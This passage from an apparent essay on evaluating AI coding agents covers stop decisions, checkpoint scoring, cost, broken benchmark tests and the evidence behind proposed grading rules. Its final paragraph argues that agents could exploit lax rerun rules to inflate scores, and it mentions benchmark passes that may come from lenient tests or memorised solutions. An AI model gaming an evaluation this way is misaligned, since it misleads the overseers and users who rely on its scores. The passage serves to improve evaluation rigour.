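This protocol leaves the stop decision with the agent, so it can't show what A or B could do with the full budget. To measure that, an evaluator could prevent the agent from stopping, but the evaluation would no longer test the agent that people will use. An agent that has finished may take an instruction to continue as a hint that its work is wrong, and change that work. In the 2023 self-correction experiments, accuracy fell when models reviewed their own answers. Newer agents may handle this better, but some of the coding agents that Cim and colleagues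 studied broke correct fixes even without being prompted to continue.

Changing when an agent stops can affect the rest of its behavior. Yang and colleagues trained a model to stop at random points in its own past runs, instead of after its tests had passed twice. The model then stopped early and solved only 2.2% of tasks.

Scoring at set checkpoints is a gentler alternative. The software saves a copy of the work at fixed points, such as each quarter of the budget, and the grader scores the copies after the episode. If the agent stops early, its final result carries forward to the later checkpoints. Suppose 30 of 100 episodes hold a correct patch at the first checkpoint, 48 at the second, 55 at the third and 54 at the end. The last figure is success as deployed, the same result an evaluator would get by scoring each episode where the agent stopped. The earlier figures show how quickly the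 agent reached correct patches, and that one more episode was correct at the third checkpoint than at the end.

Only the final checkpoint measures the success users would see in deployment, because they can't pick the best version. Checkpoints also can't show what an agent would have achieved if it had kept working. Some grading disturbs the work, as when InfraBench restarts services to see whether a repair lasts. Grading partway through would therefore need a copy of the whole system, which is difficult with physical machines.

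A single score at a fixed budget also hides large differences in efficiency. Gao and colleagues estimated the cost of running each agent on their 12 tasks three times. Cursor's agent with Grok 4.5 earned at least half the credit in 86% of its attempts, for about $15. Claude Code with Fable 5 reached that mark in 92% of attempts, for $58, and Google's agent with Gemini 3.5 Flash in 67%, for $194. In Yang and colleagues' runs, someone who knew the hidden test results could have saved 73% to 90% of the cost without losing any successes. For their main model in mini-SWE-agent, about half the saving would have come from stopping as soon as a patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning runs that never succeeded.

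The hidden grader can also be wrong. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts how OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because its tests rejected correct patches over details the task never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July after an audit found that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken.

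By then the best score on those public tasks had reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of that score came from broken ones. The model may have passed those because the tests were too lenient or because it had seen the solutions in training. An audit that reviews only failed patches would miss these passes. Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with the results of such an audit and a second score on the cleaner tasks. OpenAI published its overall finding but didn't identify the broken tasks, so outsiders can't calculate that second score.

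Even when a test is sound, errors can also arise in how the agent's work is passed to it. Before Yang and colleagues corrected how they extracted patches, some models' success rates were up to seven points too low.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

Grading every episode has the strongest support, because regrading HAL's stored episodes changed the scores of real agents and erased most of a published gap. The empty agent's score on τ-bench is equally direct evidence for a do-nothing baseline, and the VRL-Bench experiments support plain retry. The evidence that repeated runs are needed comes from 60,000 episodes, but all of them come from one benchmark and three open models. Mathematical proofs support the anytime-valid rules, provided the recorded results are sound.

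The case for the rules on stop reasons, reruns and disclosure rests mainly on argument. It is clear how an agent could benefit from a lax rerun rule, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured how often agents do. Their projects show that a team can apply strict rules across hundreds of episodes. A direct test would score the same agents under strict and lax rules and compare the results.
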